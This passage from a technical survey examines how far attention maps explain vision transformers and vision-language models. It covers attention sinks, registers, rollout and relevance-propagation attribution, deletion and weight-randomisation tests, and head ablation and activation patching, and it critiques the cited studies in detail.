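The comparison is limited because each version was trained only once, and the two versions with the penalty started with much larger scaling factors on what each layer adds. The larger factors alone don't prevent good features, because the combined version also started with them. In a separate set of runs with a different probe, three baselines that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 1.6 points on VOC. The combined version's 0.9-point lead over the baseline could therefore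 be chance. The 7-point drop with the penalty alone is harder to attribute to chance.

The fall in no-op sinks from 0.25 to 0.00 appears only under the looser counting rule, because the baseline has almost none under the strict rule. Broadcast sinks increased under both rules. Under the strict rule, which requires every token to give the sink at least half of its attention, they rose from 0.02 to 1.56 per image.

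The function of these new sinks is less certain. Fesser and colleagues classified them by the length of their value vectors, but the gate acts after the head has mixed the values. A gated head could attend to a sink with an ordinary value vector and then multiply the result by nearly zero. That sink would be classified as a broadcast sink even though it works as a no-op. Because the gate can cancel a sink's output, there is less pressure during training to shorten its value vector, so some of the 3.80 may be no-ops. Measuring each sink's contribution after the gate would distinguish these from sinks that do broadcast.

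Registers had a clearer benefit in the separate set of runs, which covered three seeds and 100 epochs. ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 69.3%, while the ADE20K score rose from 16.6 to 18.7 and the VOC score from 43.8 to 49.9. With both registers and gating, the ADE20K and VOC scores were about 20 and 52. As in Darcet and colleagues' experiments, registers improved the representation of patches rather than that of the whole image.

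### Clean maps in large models

Lappe and Giese asked whether the clean maps of models with registers show how CLS forms its summary. People who read the maps this way rely on what Lappe and Giese call the patch integration assumption, that the final summary is a weighted average of patch features with the attention weights as its weights. In a model with registers, a head in the last layer gives CLS

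o_CLS = Σ_patches a_i v_i + Σ_registers a_j v_j

and the heatmap shows only the weights in the first sum. (The contribution of CLS to itself comes later.)

They first measured how CLS divides its attention between patches and registers, using four sizes of DINOv2 with registers and photographs from COCO. Most of the attention went to patches in the small and base models, but more went to registers in the large and giant models. The split also varied greatly in the giant model, where CLS attended mainly to patches for some photographs and almost ignored them for others.

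A large weight can belong to a short value, so their next test removed one group at a time. They set CLS's attention to the registers to zero, or its attention to the patches, and compared the result with the normal output using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

Each row of X is the normal output for one image, and the same row of Y is the altered output for that image, after subtracting the average over images from both. XXᵀ contains the similarity between every pair of images. CKA is 1 if the two outputs have the same pattern of similarities, for instance if both place images of dogs close together and far from images of cars, and it approaches 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

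In the small and base models, the output from patches alone was almost perfectly aligned with the normal output. This alignment was weaker in larger models. In the giant model, the output from registers alone was closer to the normal output than the output from patches alone was. The results were the same on ImageNet photographs.

For a third test, Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the normal CLS output for one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested it on the partial outputs. It did poorly on the patch-only outputs of the two larger models. They conclude that these models don't extract class information from the patch features.

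That goes further than the test allows. If the registers add a constant vector, as the broadcast sinks in Fesser and colleagues' experiments largely did, removing them shifts every output by the same amount. A classifier trained on normal outputs could then fail even if the patches alone still separate the classes. Training a second classifier on the patch-only outputs would show whether they do. The CKA result doesn't have this problem, because CKA subtracts the average, which removes any constant.

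The same caution applies to Lappe and Giese's most striking example, a photograph for which the giant model's map is visibly clean but the patches' contribution is almost at right angles to the total output (cosine similarity −0.0092). They note that other images show smaller gaps. Suppose the registers contribute (100, 0) for every image and the patches contribute (0, 1) for this one. The cosine similarity between the patches' contribution and the total is then about 0.01, although everything specific to the image came from the patches. The CKA comparison is the stronger evidence that the map is a poor guide in large models.

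### The route through CLS itself

Lappe and Giese then turned to DINOv2 models without registers, where CLS has another way to bypass the patches. The skip connection, which carries the residual stream from layer to layer, gives CLS in the last layer

z′_CLS = Σ_patches a_i v_i + a_CLS v_CLS + z_CLS

The last two terms come from CLS. The heatmap shows neither, and z_CLS has no attention weight. Lappe and Giese compared the length of the patch sum with that of the last two terms together. Both parts mattered in the three smaller models, but in the giant model the CLS part was far longer.

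They also compared CLS after each layer with its final state. In the smaller models, CLS changed abruptly in the last layer. In the giant model, it changed gradually and was already very close to its final state before the last layer. The giant model's last layer therefore makes small corrections to CLS, and the usual heatmap shows where those corrections come from. Measured with CKA, patches alone again didn't reproduce the output of the larger models.

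Sun and colleagues replaced the registers of the giant DINOv2 with averages without lowering its ImageNet accuracy, which seems to conflict with Lappe and Giese's finding that registers dominate the summary. The two results may be compatible, because Lappe and Giese left out the skip connection when they compared registers with patches. Their finding therefore concerns what attention adds in the last layer, and most of the final vector may arrive through the skip connection, as it does in the giant model without registers.

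The image information in that vector still comes from the patches. CLS and the registers start out identical for every image, so any information they hold about a particular image came from patch tokens in some layer. The last-layer map doesn't show which layer or which patches.

Lappe and Giese suggest that large models have more capacity than their training task needs and therefore finish the summary early. Depth could also explain the result. The giant model has 40 layers and the Base model has 12, so each layer may add a smaller part of the total. Comparing models with the same number of parameters but different depths would separate the two explanations.

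Lappe and Giese recommend building future models without registers and without a CLS token in the hidden layers, and regularising the patch tokens directly, as SINDER does. DINOv3, by contrast, kept its registers. Lappe and Giese leave open whether their design would reduce accuracy. Jiang and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a model would also need something to replace the attention sinks, such as a gate or a fixed key and value in each head.

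The result is reassuring for users of the small and base DINOv2 models, where the patches supply nearly everything that attention adds to CLS in the last layer.

### Sinks in vision-language models

A vision-language model passes image tokens to a language model, which attends to them together with the words of the question. A few image tokens often receive a large share of this attention whatever the question is. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied these tokens in ten models, using questions about small details in large photographs. They count an image token as a sink if it lies outside a box around the object the question is about and gets at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread equally.

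Language models have a sink among the text tokens too. Zhang and colleagues found that the keys of image sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of this text sink. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens drew 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. With a random key of the same length, the same tokens drew at most 9%.

This suggests a small edit. If u is the direction of the text sink's key, the edit changes the key k of each suspected sink to

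k − (k · u − m) u

where m is the median of k · u over all image tokens. The token keeps its value and loses only the part of its key that attracted attention. The table shows the effect on the four models with full attention and image sinks, and on one Gemma-4 model:

| Model | Largest share of image attention (%) | Brightest token in the target box (% of images) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
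| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25 → 4 | 0 → 47 | 73 → 73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24 → 5 | 0 → 41 | 73 → 73 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34 → 5 | 0 → 72 | 71 → 68 |
| Pixtral-12B | 57 → 2 | 0 → 16 | 50 → 50 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 41 → 39 | 0 → 0 | 39 → 36 |

In the first four models, the edit changed the map completely, but the edited models gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99% of the questions. The attention that the sinks lost went back to the text sink, and attention to the target did not change. The target became the brightest spot only because the sinks were no longer brighter. Before the edit, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output, much like no-op sinks.

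In Gemma-4, by contrast, most layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, so question tokens often can't attend to the text sink, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have values of ordinary size, and the edit changed the models' outputs without cleaning the maps. Two 2-billion-parameter models with weak sinks also lost up to seven points of accuracy. The result therefore holds only for a certain kind of sink, not for every bright image token.

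These sinks seem to depend mainly on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder, but sinks take 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second. The finding therefore may not conflict with that of Luo and colleagues, who reported that vision-language models need the global information in sink tokens, because they studied sinks that came from the vision transformer.

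Clean maps were useful for choosing where to zoom in. When the model became uncertain, Zhang and colleagues cropped the region with the most attention and showed the crop to the model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the target 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned map. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark tested with both maps, accuracy rose by 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw one.

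Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cleaned map again shows where the model looks. Their evidence shows that the map locates the object better, which helps with cropping, but not that the model's answer depends on the map's bright region. When they forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the target rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy didn't change.

### What a reader can infer from a cleaned map

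| Remedy | What the cleaned map supports | What still needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained registers | Bright patches in the new model are less likely to be high-norm outliers | How much attention went to registers, and how much the last layer adds to CLS |
| Test-time register | The spots that vanished came from register neurons, and their place didn't matter for classification | Whether the output depends on the patches that remain bright |
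| SINDER | Neighbouring patches have similar features | Whether the image or the training constraint made them similar |
| Gating and global pathway | A head can add nothing without an empty token | What the gate lets through, and what travels along the pathway |
| Key edit in vision-language models | In the four full-attention models with sinks, the vanished spots had little effect on the answers | Whether the answer depends on the region that is now brightest |

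Gating adds a new way to misread an attention map. The gate multiplies a head's output after attention has mixed the values, so the map can be bright over a dog even when the gate blocks nearly all the information from that region. The global pathway also carries information that doesn't appear in any attention map.

Two numbers would help readers interpret an attention map from the last layer of an ordinary vision transformer. The first is the share of the CLS token's attention that went to patches, and the second is the length of the patches' contribution vector relative to the vector CLS already held. Both can be computed from the same run that produces the map. If either is small, the map, however detailed, shows only where a minor part of the CLS summary came from.

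## From attention weights to attribution maps

To estimate how much each patch contributes to an output, most attribution methods for vision transformers start with the attention weights and add information that the weights leave out, such as the earlier layers, the value vectors or the effect on the class score. The reasons for adding this information go back to a 2019 dispute about text models, a year before the vision transformer was introduced.

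### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then average the results with one attention layer. They argued that if the attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

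Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. They used a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts, but rose to about 0.65 for both in a simpler network that processes every word separately before averaging. In the recurrent networks, attention agreed similarly weakly with a second measure, the effect of leaving out one word at a time. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither measure is a ground truth, but the two mostly agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

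They then changed the trained models' attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights that were as different as possible but moved the output by at most 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. An exception was a model that looked for diabetes in hospital notes. Changing its attention weights did change its output when the notes described a diabetic patient, perhaps because a few words were decisive.

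Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is a single number, which means many different weightings are bound to give the same answer. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

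Some of the datasets were also poor tests, because the models performed almost as well without learned attention weights. Giving every word equal weight lowered the score for sorting news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, though the weights differed less from the originals than those found in Jain and Wallace's search. On film reviews, the imitating model scored 0.906 and the original 0.902.

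The imitator's weights were less useful than the original model's when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.700 with the imitator's and 0.863 with equal weights. The original weights therefore pick out informative words. But the simple network is a new model, like a linear probe, so its success doesn't show how the original model used those words.

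### What carries over to images

Jain and Wallace suspected that attention weights were misleading because the network had already combined information from different words. Each vector that the attention layer averages can contain information from the whole text, but a heatmap assigns its weight to a single word. The better agreement in networks that process words separately supports this explanation. Patches in a vision transformer exchange information in every layer, so the same concern applies to an attention map from the last layer.

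The shuffling result is less likely to carry over. If all the value vectors in a head are alike, shuffling the weights doesn't change the output. In a head with a no-op sink, however, shuffling would move most of the weight to tokens with ordinary values. The output could change a lot even though the brightest patch had contributed almost nothing, so sensitivity to the weights doesn't make the map a good guide to which patches contributed.

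Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, compared complete trained models, which avoids the objection about artificial weights. The models' task was to predict brackets. After "[(", for example, the only correct closing bracket is ")". An obvious method is to attend to the last unmatched open bracket.

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer. The models were at least 97% accurate, but most did not attend in the obvious way. Wen and colleagues compared pairs of attention matrices by adding up the squared differences between their weights. Across 40 random starting points, the average difference was 2.20 with position embeddings and 2.27 without, not far below the 2.85 for random attention. Models that had to attend equally to everything exceeded 99% accuracy.

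Equal attention can work because a completed pair of brackets no longer matters. If the contributions of its two brackets cancel, the rest of the network can find the unmatched bracket from the sum. Wen and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on the architecture, perfect prediction at every length requires this cancellation. In their trained models, the contributions cancelled only partly, and the models did worse on sequences about 16 times as long.

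When Wen and colleagues restricted what the first layer could compute, the variation in attention fell to 0.24, so how much attention can vary depends on the architecture. A small bracket model is also weak evidence of how much two vision transformers differ. The experiment shows that equally accurate models can have different attention patterns, and that we can't assume a model uses the method that seems natural to us. It doesn't settle whether attention is a good guide to what a particular model does.

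### From one layer to all of them

The simplest map averages the CLS row of the last layer over the H heads:

map_j = (1/H) Σ_h A_CLS,j

Attention rollout adds the earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it for text models. They average the heads in each layer, mix the result equally with the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream, and multiply the layers together:

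Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

rollout = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1

Each entry of the product adds up all the routes from an input token to a final token. The weight of a route is the product of the weights along it, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows for three tokens and two layers. Suppose the tokens are CLS, a patch of dog and a patch of sky, with these attention weights:

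| Attending token | To CLS | To dog | To sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS, layer 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dog, layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sky, layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| CLS, layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Mixing with the identity matrix turns the last row into 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40. The first-layer rows become (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for CLS, (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for the dog and (0.05, 0.40, 0.55) for the sky. Rollout then gives

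dog: 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.23

sky: 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.25

In the last-layer map, the sky is eight times as bright as the dog. In the rollout map, the two are almost equally bright, because the sky token put most of its attention on the dog in layer 1. The rollout map is better if the sky token stores information about the dog and CLS reads it. If the sky token is a no-op sink in layer 2, no information passes through it, but rollout still adds 0.16 to the dog's score and 0.22 to the sky's for that route. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so rollout produces the same map.

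Rollout's equal mix of attention with the identity matrix is also an assumption. In the last layer of the giant DINOv2, the part of the summary that came from CLS itself was far longer than the part from the patches. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses rollout to describe exchange through attention, not exactly how the tokens change.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.29 with last-layer attention and 0.71 with rollout. In a second model, which judged sentiment, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout's advantage therefore depends heavily on the model or the task.

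### Weighting by the value vector

Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, the length of each weighted vector, corrects for short values within one head:

map_j = |A_ij f(x_j)|, where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

W_V and b_V produce the value vector, and W_O is the head's output matrix. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around its average within a head, so the correction is modest for most tokens. It matters most for the few tokens with unusually short vectors, including the no-op sinks.

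Length still ignores direction, so a vector that lowers the score for "dog" would look the same as one that raises it.

### Adding the class score

Gradients bring in the direction that matters for a class. Let y be the score for "dog" and let g_i be its gradient with respect to o_i, the head's output for token i. Because o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, the gradient with respect to an attention weight is

∂y/∂A_ij = g_i · v_j

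Multiplying this by the weight gives A_ij (g_i · v_j), an estimate of what token j contributes to the dog score through that head. Suppose g = (1, 0). A patch of sky with weight 0.8 and value (0, 0.1) contributes 0, while a patch of dog with weight 0.1 and value (2, 0) contributes 0.2. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, because later layers may respond differently when the whole contribution is removed.

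Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, apply this product in every layer:

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + Ā R

The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. R starts as the identity matrix, and after the last layer, its CLS row is the map. Multiplying by R traces contributions back through earlier layers, as rollout does, but this method produces different maps for different classes.

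Dropping negative results before averaging can make a patch appear to support a class when its effects cancel out. For example, if one head adds 0.3 to the dog score through a patch and another subtracts 0.3 through the same patch, the net effect is zero, but the method records an average of 0.15.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that exposed the boat classifier's reliance on water, starts from the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. For a layer with inputs x_j and weights w_ji, the basic rule is

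R_j = Σ_i (x_j w_ji / Σ_k x_k w_ki) R_i

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The total relevance stays the same, a property called conservation.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) explains that two parts of a transformer cause problems for this rule. One is the skip connection. If it adds 100 and −99 to get 1, the two terms receive relevances of 100 and −99, which sum correctly but can grow very large over many layers. The other is the product of attention weights and values. The rule gives the full relevance to each factor, which doubles the total.

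Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevances to keep them bounded. In the skip-connection example, the two terms end up with about 0.50 each. The total is right again, but the term that worked against the result now has positive relevance. Their map combines the rescaled relevance of each attention matrix with its gradient, and then multiplies the layers together:

Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A ⊙ R_A)⁺

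Most of the benefit seems to come from this combination rather than from the multiplication across layers. Chefer and colleagues masked the pixels of ImageNet photographs, starting with those each map ranked as most important, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area means that the map ranked the important pixels higher. The full method scored 17.0, a version that used only the last layer scored 18.0, and plain attention from the last layer scored 24.0.

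AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead uses rules designed for attention and propagates relevance all the way to the input. It solves the doubling problem by giving half the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values:

R(A_ij) = Σ_p A_ij v_jp R(o_ip) / (2 o_ip)

Here p runs over the components of the vectors. A further rule covers the softmax. If e_ij is the score from which the softmax computes A_ij, then

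R(e_ij) = e_ij (R(A_ij) − A_ij Σ_k R(A_ik))

With this rule, a no-op sink can receive relevance even though its value is almost zero, because its high score takes attention away from other tokens. That is reasonable, since the sink affects the output by taking this attention. But the rule also depends on the size of the scores themselves, so adding the same amount to all of a query's scores changes how the rule divides the relevance, even though the query's attention stays the same.

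Such rules have to cover every operation in the network. *HiLRP* extended attention-aware LRP to five hierarchical transformers without adding rules for the steps that reduce the grid's resolution. Total relevance fell to exactly zero in four and more than tripled in the fifth.

LeGrad, which Bousselham and colleagues published in 2025, is simpler. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, drops negative values, and averages over heads, attending tokens and layers:

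map_j = average over l, h and i of (∂y_l/∂A_ij)⁺

The score y_l comes from applying the classifier to the tokens after layer l. LeGrad doesn't multiply by the attention weight, so it measures how much the score would rise if the model attended more to patch j. A patch that receives almost no attention can therefore appear bright in the map. Because each layer has its own score, LeGrad also doesn't trace information through one patch token to another.

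The formulas imply different treatment of sinks and storage:

| Method | No-op sink | Broadcast sink | Token that stores global information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | Bright | Bright | Bright at the token's own position |
| Rollout | Bright | Bright | Credit divided between its position and the patches it attended to |
| Value norm | Dark | Bright | Bright if its value vector carries the information |
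| Gradient-weighted relevance | Dark | Bright if the shared vector raises the class score | Part of the credit goes to the patches it drew on |
| AttnLRP | Little credit through its value, possibly more through its score | Credit goes back to whatever produced the shared vector | Credit goes back to the patches it drew on |
| LeGrad | Dark | Bright if more of the shared vector would raise the class score | Bright at its own position if attending to it helps |

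These expectations come from the formulas, not from measurements. For a broadcast sink, even a correct attribution can be hard to interpret. If the shared vector is the same for every image, it may raise the dog score while providing no information about the photograph, and a map can show this constant contribution only on the patch that carries it.

### Deleting patches in order of importance

A common way to test an attribution map is to delete patches in the order the map ranks them. If the map is right, deleting the highest-ranked patches first should quickly damage the prediction, while deleting the lowest-ranked ones first should do little harm. An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the patches.

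*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) masks the 196 patches of an image one at a time in both orders and measures the area under each curve:

faithfulness = area (lowest first) − area (highest first)

A random ranking would score about 0, because the order would make no difference. The paper reports these scores for four methods:

| | Rollout | LRP | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, lowest first | 0.474 | 0.514 | 0.530 | 0.548 |
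| ImageNet, highest first | 0.205 | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.165 |
| ImageNet, faithfulness | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC with two classes, faithfulness | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |

AGCAM combines attention with gradients, and BiCAM, the paper's own method, also keeps the evidence against a class. Rollout scores well above 0 on ImageNet but falls far behind on VOC. One likely reason is that it gives the same map for every class, which is a greater handicap when an image contains objects from several classes.

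BiCAM's lead over AGCAM on ImageNet comes entirely from the test that deletes the lowest-ranked patches first. AGCAM is slightly better at finding the patches whose removal does the most damage, a difference that a single faithfulness score does not show.

The result for "LRP" also depends on which set of rules the name refers to. In Chefer and colleagues' test on ViT-Base, plain LRP had an area of 43.5 when they deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first and 41.9 when they deleted the highest-ranked first. The difference was only 1.6, so its ranking was barely better than random. The difference was 21.6 for last-layer attention, 33.1 for rollout and 37.1 for Chefer and colleagues' own method.

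Rankings of methods can change with the data. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied several methods to ViT-Tiny, deleted the highest-ranked regions first, and measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. On one dataset, rollout had an area of 0.221. Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by their gradients, had 0.492, about the same as a random map (0.480). On MVTec AD, a dataset of defects in manufactured objects, rollout's area was 0.770. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, did better there than both rollout and last-layer attention.

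Grad-CAM's poor result may come from where it takes its features. Chefer and colleagues point out that when a classifier reads only the final CLS token, the gradient is zero for all the final patch tokens. If Grad-CAM takes its features from those tokens, it can't rank the patches. A low score can therefore reflect how researchers adapted a method to transformers.

Papers also differ on whether a larger or smaller area under the deletion curve is better. *DAVE* (2026), which compares its own method with LeGrad, AttnLRP and Chefer and colleagues' method, treats a flatter curve with a larger area as better. The industrial study treats a smaller area as better, although it also calls the test deletion.

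### Why deletion creates unfamiliar images

A photograph with half its patches painted grey is unlike the images most models were trained on. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the lost content, the unfamiliar grey squares, or shapes that the squares happen to form, as when a network classified a masked panda as a soccer ball.

Deletion scores also depend on the fill colour, because a fill removes little from a region of similar colour. For a photograph of a black dog, a map that ranks the dog highest could score poorly with black fill and well with white. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested nine kinds of fill on a vision transformer with 6,000 explanations, and called the deletion test unreliable because its ranking of attribution methods changed so much with the fill. The insertion test was somewhat more stable but also depended on the fill.

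Removing tokens instead of painting over their patches avoids having to choose a fill colour, but the softmax then redistributes the removed tokens' attention weight to the remaining tokens. Removing a no-op sink may therefore change the output even though the sink contributed no information about the image.

Painting over a patch leaves its token in place, where it can still act as a sink or store information about the dog. A deletion test would therefore penalise a map for highlighting a storage token, even if the model needs the information stored there. That penalty is appropriate for a user who wants to know which pixels matter, but not for a researcher studying how information moves through the network.

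### Overlap with the object

Another common test compares the map with a hand-drawn object mask. It creates no unfamiliar images but, like the pointing game, gives high scores to plausible maps whether or not they are faithful. If a model relies on the boat itself to recognise boats in 80 photographs and on the water in another 20, a method that always outlines the boat gets a perfect score, while a faithful method loses marks for highlighting the water in the 20 photographs where the user most needs to know about it.

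Overlap may still be a reasonable substitute when the model mostly relies on objects. In Chefer and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, ranking six methods by overlap gave the same order as ranking them by how much performance fell when the highest-ranked pixels were deleted first. Overlap was 62.0 for their own method, 55.4 for rollout, 46.4 for last-layer attention and 32.9 for plain LRP. But these rankings use averages over thousands of photographs, which can hide a minority of images in which the model uses the background. The two rankings could also differ on a dataset with stronger shortcuts.

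### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing a map by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, starting with the classifier and working back towards the input, and recomputing the map at each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. The test needs no object masks or deleted pixels. Some popular methods for convolutional networks failed it, producing maps that resembled the edges in the image whatever the weights were.

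For a vision transformer, the effect of the first step, randomising the classifier, follows from the formulas without an experiment. Last-layer attention, rollout and value-norm maps don't use the classifier, so they stay the same. The CLS map would therefore be identical for a good classifier and one that performs at chance. Gradient and relevance methods start from the class score, so their maps would normally change.

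Randomising earlier layers is an easier test for attention maps to pass, because it also changes the queries and keys. A bright sink in the corner might disappear when the trained weights that produced it are randomised. The map would then pass the test, even though the patch under the sink contributed nothing to the answer.

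## Testing a head by changing it

Researchers can test whether a model's output depends on a head by changing the head while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. This test is more direct than attribution maps, which estimate contributions from an ordinary run, or deletion tests, which change the image. However, the result also depends on what replaces the head's original activation.

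### Zero, mean or another image

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero to test what happens without it. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average over many images, which tests whether the model depends on what the head adds for this particular image. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on another image, which tests whether the model's answer shifts towards its answer for that other image.

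Suppose a head adds (10, 1) to the CLS token for dogs and (10, −1) for cats. The first component is constant and the second is evidence for "dog" over "cat". In a dataset with equal numbers of both, the three replacements have these effects on a dog photograph:

| Replacement | What the head adds | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 1) | Nothing |
| Zero | (0, 0) | The constant and the dog evidence disappear |
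| Mean | (10, 0) | The dog evidence disappears |
| Output on a cat photograph | (10, −1) | Cat evidence replaces the dog evidence |

If later layers need the constant, zero ablation does damage unrelated to dogs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a study of language models, notes that zero is an arbitrary choice, whereas mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset. The choice of dataset therefore matters. If the average came from dog photographs alone, it would be (10, 1), and mean ablation would change nothing.

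Mean ablation can still give later layers an unfamiliar input, since no photograph in the example produces (10, 0). Resample ablation uses an output that the head does produce, but this adds evidence from the other image. If the rest of the model favours "dog" by 0.5, the answer stays "dog" under mean ablation but becomes "cat" when the head's output is replaced with its output for the cat photograph. The second result shows that the head can outweigh the rest of the model, not that the model needs the head to recognise the dog.

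### Blocking one link

Researchers can test whether a head's effect depends on one patch by blocking the attention link from CLS to that patch. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes this kind of change from replacing a component everywhere. Changing a sky patch's value vector affects every token that attends to the patch, while blocking the link from CLS to the patch affects only the CLS update.

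Blocking a link before the softmax can give a very different result from blocking it after. Suppose CLS gives 0.6 of its weight to a no-op sink and 0.4 to other tokens. Setting the 0.6 to zero after the softmax barely changes the head's output. Excluding the sink before the softmax makes every other contribution 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as large, which can change the output a lot.

Blocking a link may also have little effect because the information can reach CLS by another route. Another head may read the same patch, or a neighbouring patch may collect the information and pass it to CLS one layer later.

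### Patching between two images

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Resample ablation is one form of this. The test is more precise with a matched pair of images, such as a photograph of a dog on a lawn and a copy with the dog painted out.

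Researchers can patch in either direction. Inserting a head's output from the dogless copy into the original run tests whether the answer "dog" needs that head's normal output. *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for language reward models, describes this as a test of necessity. Inserting the original output into the dogless run tests whether that output alone can restore the answer, which *reward-lens* describes as a test of sufficiency.

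The two tests can give different results. If two heads carry the same evidence and either one is enough, replacing one in the original run changes nothing, but restoring either in the dogless run brings back "dog". If the answer depends on both heads, replacing either one removes "dog", but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

Unrelated photographs make poor pairs for patching individual tokens, because the same position might show grass in one and a face in the other. Even with a good pair, a successful patch can mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work on language models in which patching part of an activation changed behaviour through a dormant pathway instead of the one that normally carries the information. It also notes that results depend on how the patch's effect is measured. For example, a patch can cut the dog score's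 lead over the next class from 6 to 4 without changing accuracy.

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also uses the method, but on patches instead of heads, to attribute a vision transformer's predictions to regions of the image.

Most of these tests no longer require custom code. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source toolkit that supports more than 75 vision and video transformers. Researchers can use it to save activations, change them during a run, display attention and search automatically for circuits, which are groups of components that work together.

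### When other heads compensate

Removing a head also changes the input to later layers, which can hide the head's importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one layer of attention heads from a language model, a later layer appeared to take over their function.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much later layers make up for a removed head by comparing the head's direct effect with the total drop in the score. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the score through the residual stream, bypassing later layers. If a head adds 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, changes in later layers have made up for the other 0.3.

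*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether other heads take over when one is removed. It finds that the opposing heads already counteract the first head in the intact model. Suppose one head adds 0.5 to the score and a later head responds by subtracting 0.3. Removing the first head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.2. The numbers are the same as before, but no head has taken over. Under either explanation, a small drop is weak evidence that a head does little.

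### Pruning a supervised vision transformer

Li and colleagues tested the 144 heads of a supervised ViT one at a time by setting each head's attention matrix to zero. They measured the effect on both the final class probabilities and the output of the head's own layer. They used 1,000 ImageNet images from the ten classes the model predicted best and the ten it predicted worst.

Two first-layer heads had the largest effects on the final probabilities. In one, every patch attends to itself. Without this head, "macaw" was no longer among the model's top five answers for a photograph of a macaw.

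In the other head, CLS attends mainly to itself, and setting only that part of the attention matrix to zero was enough to cause the damage. But CLS enters the first layer as the same vector for every image, so this head must add a nearly constant vector to it. The head may therefore matter because of that constant rather than anything it detects in the image. Mean ablation would show whether it does.

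Removing a second-layer head in which each patch attends to the one above barely changed the predictions but greatly changed the patch vectors in that layer. Li and colleagues attribute the small effect on predictions to a third-layer head that does the same thing. This explanation is plausible, and removing both heads would test it, but they removed only one head at a time. They acknowledge that a head may matter only when another is missing.

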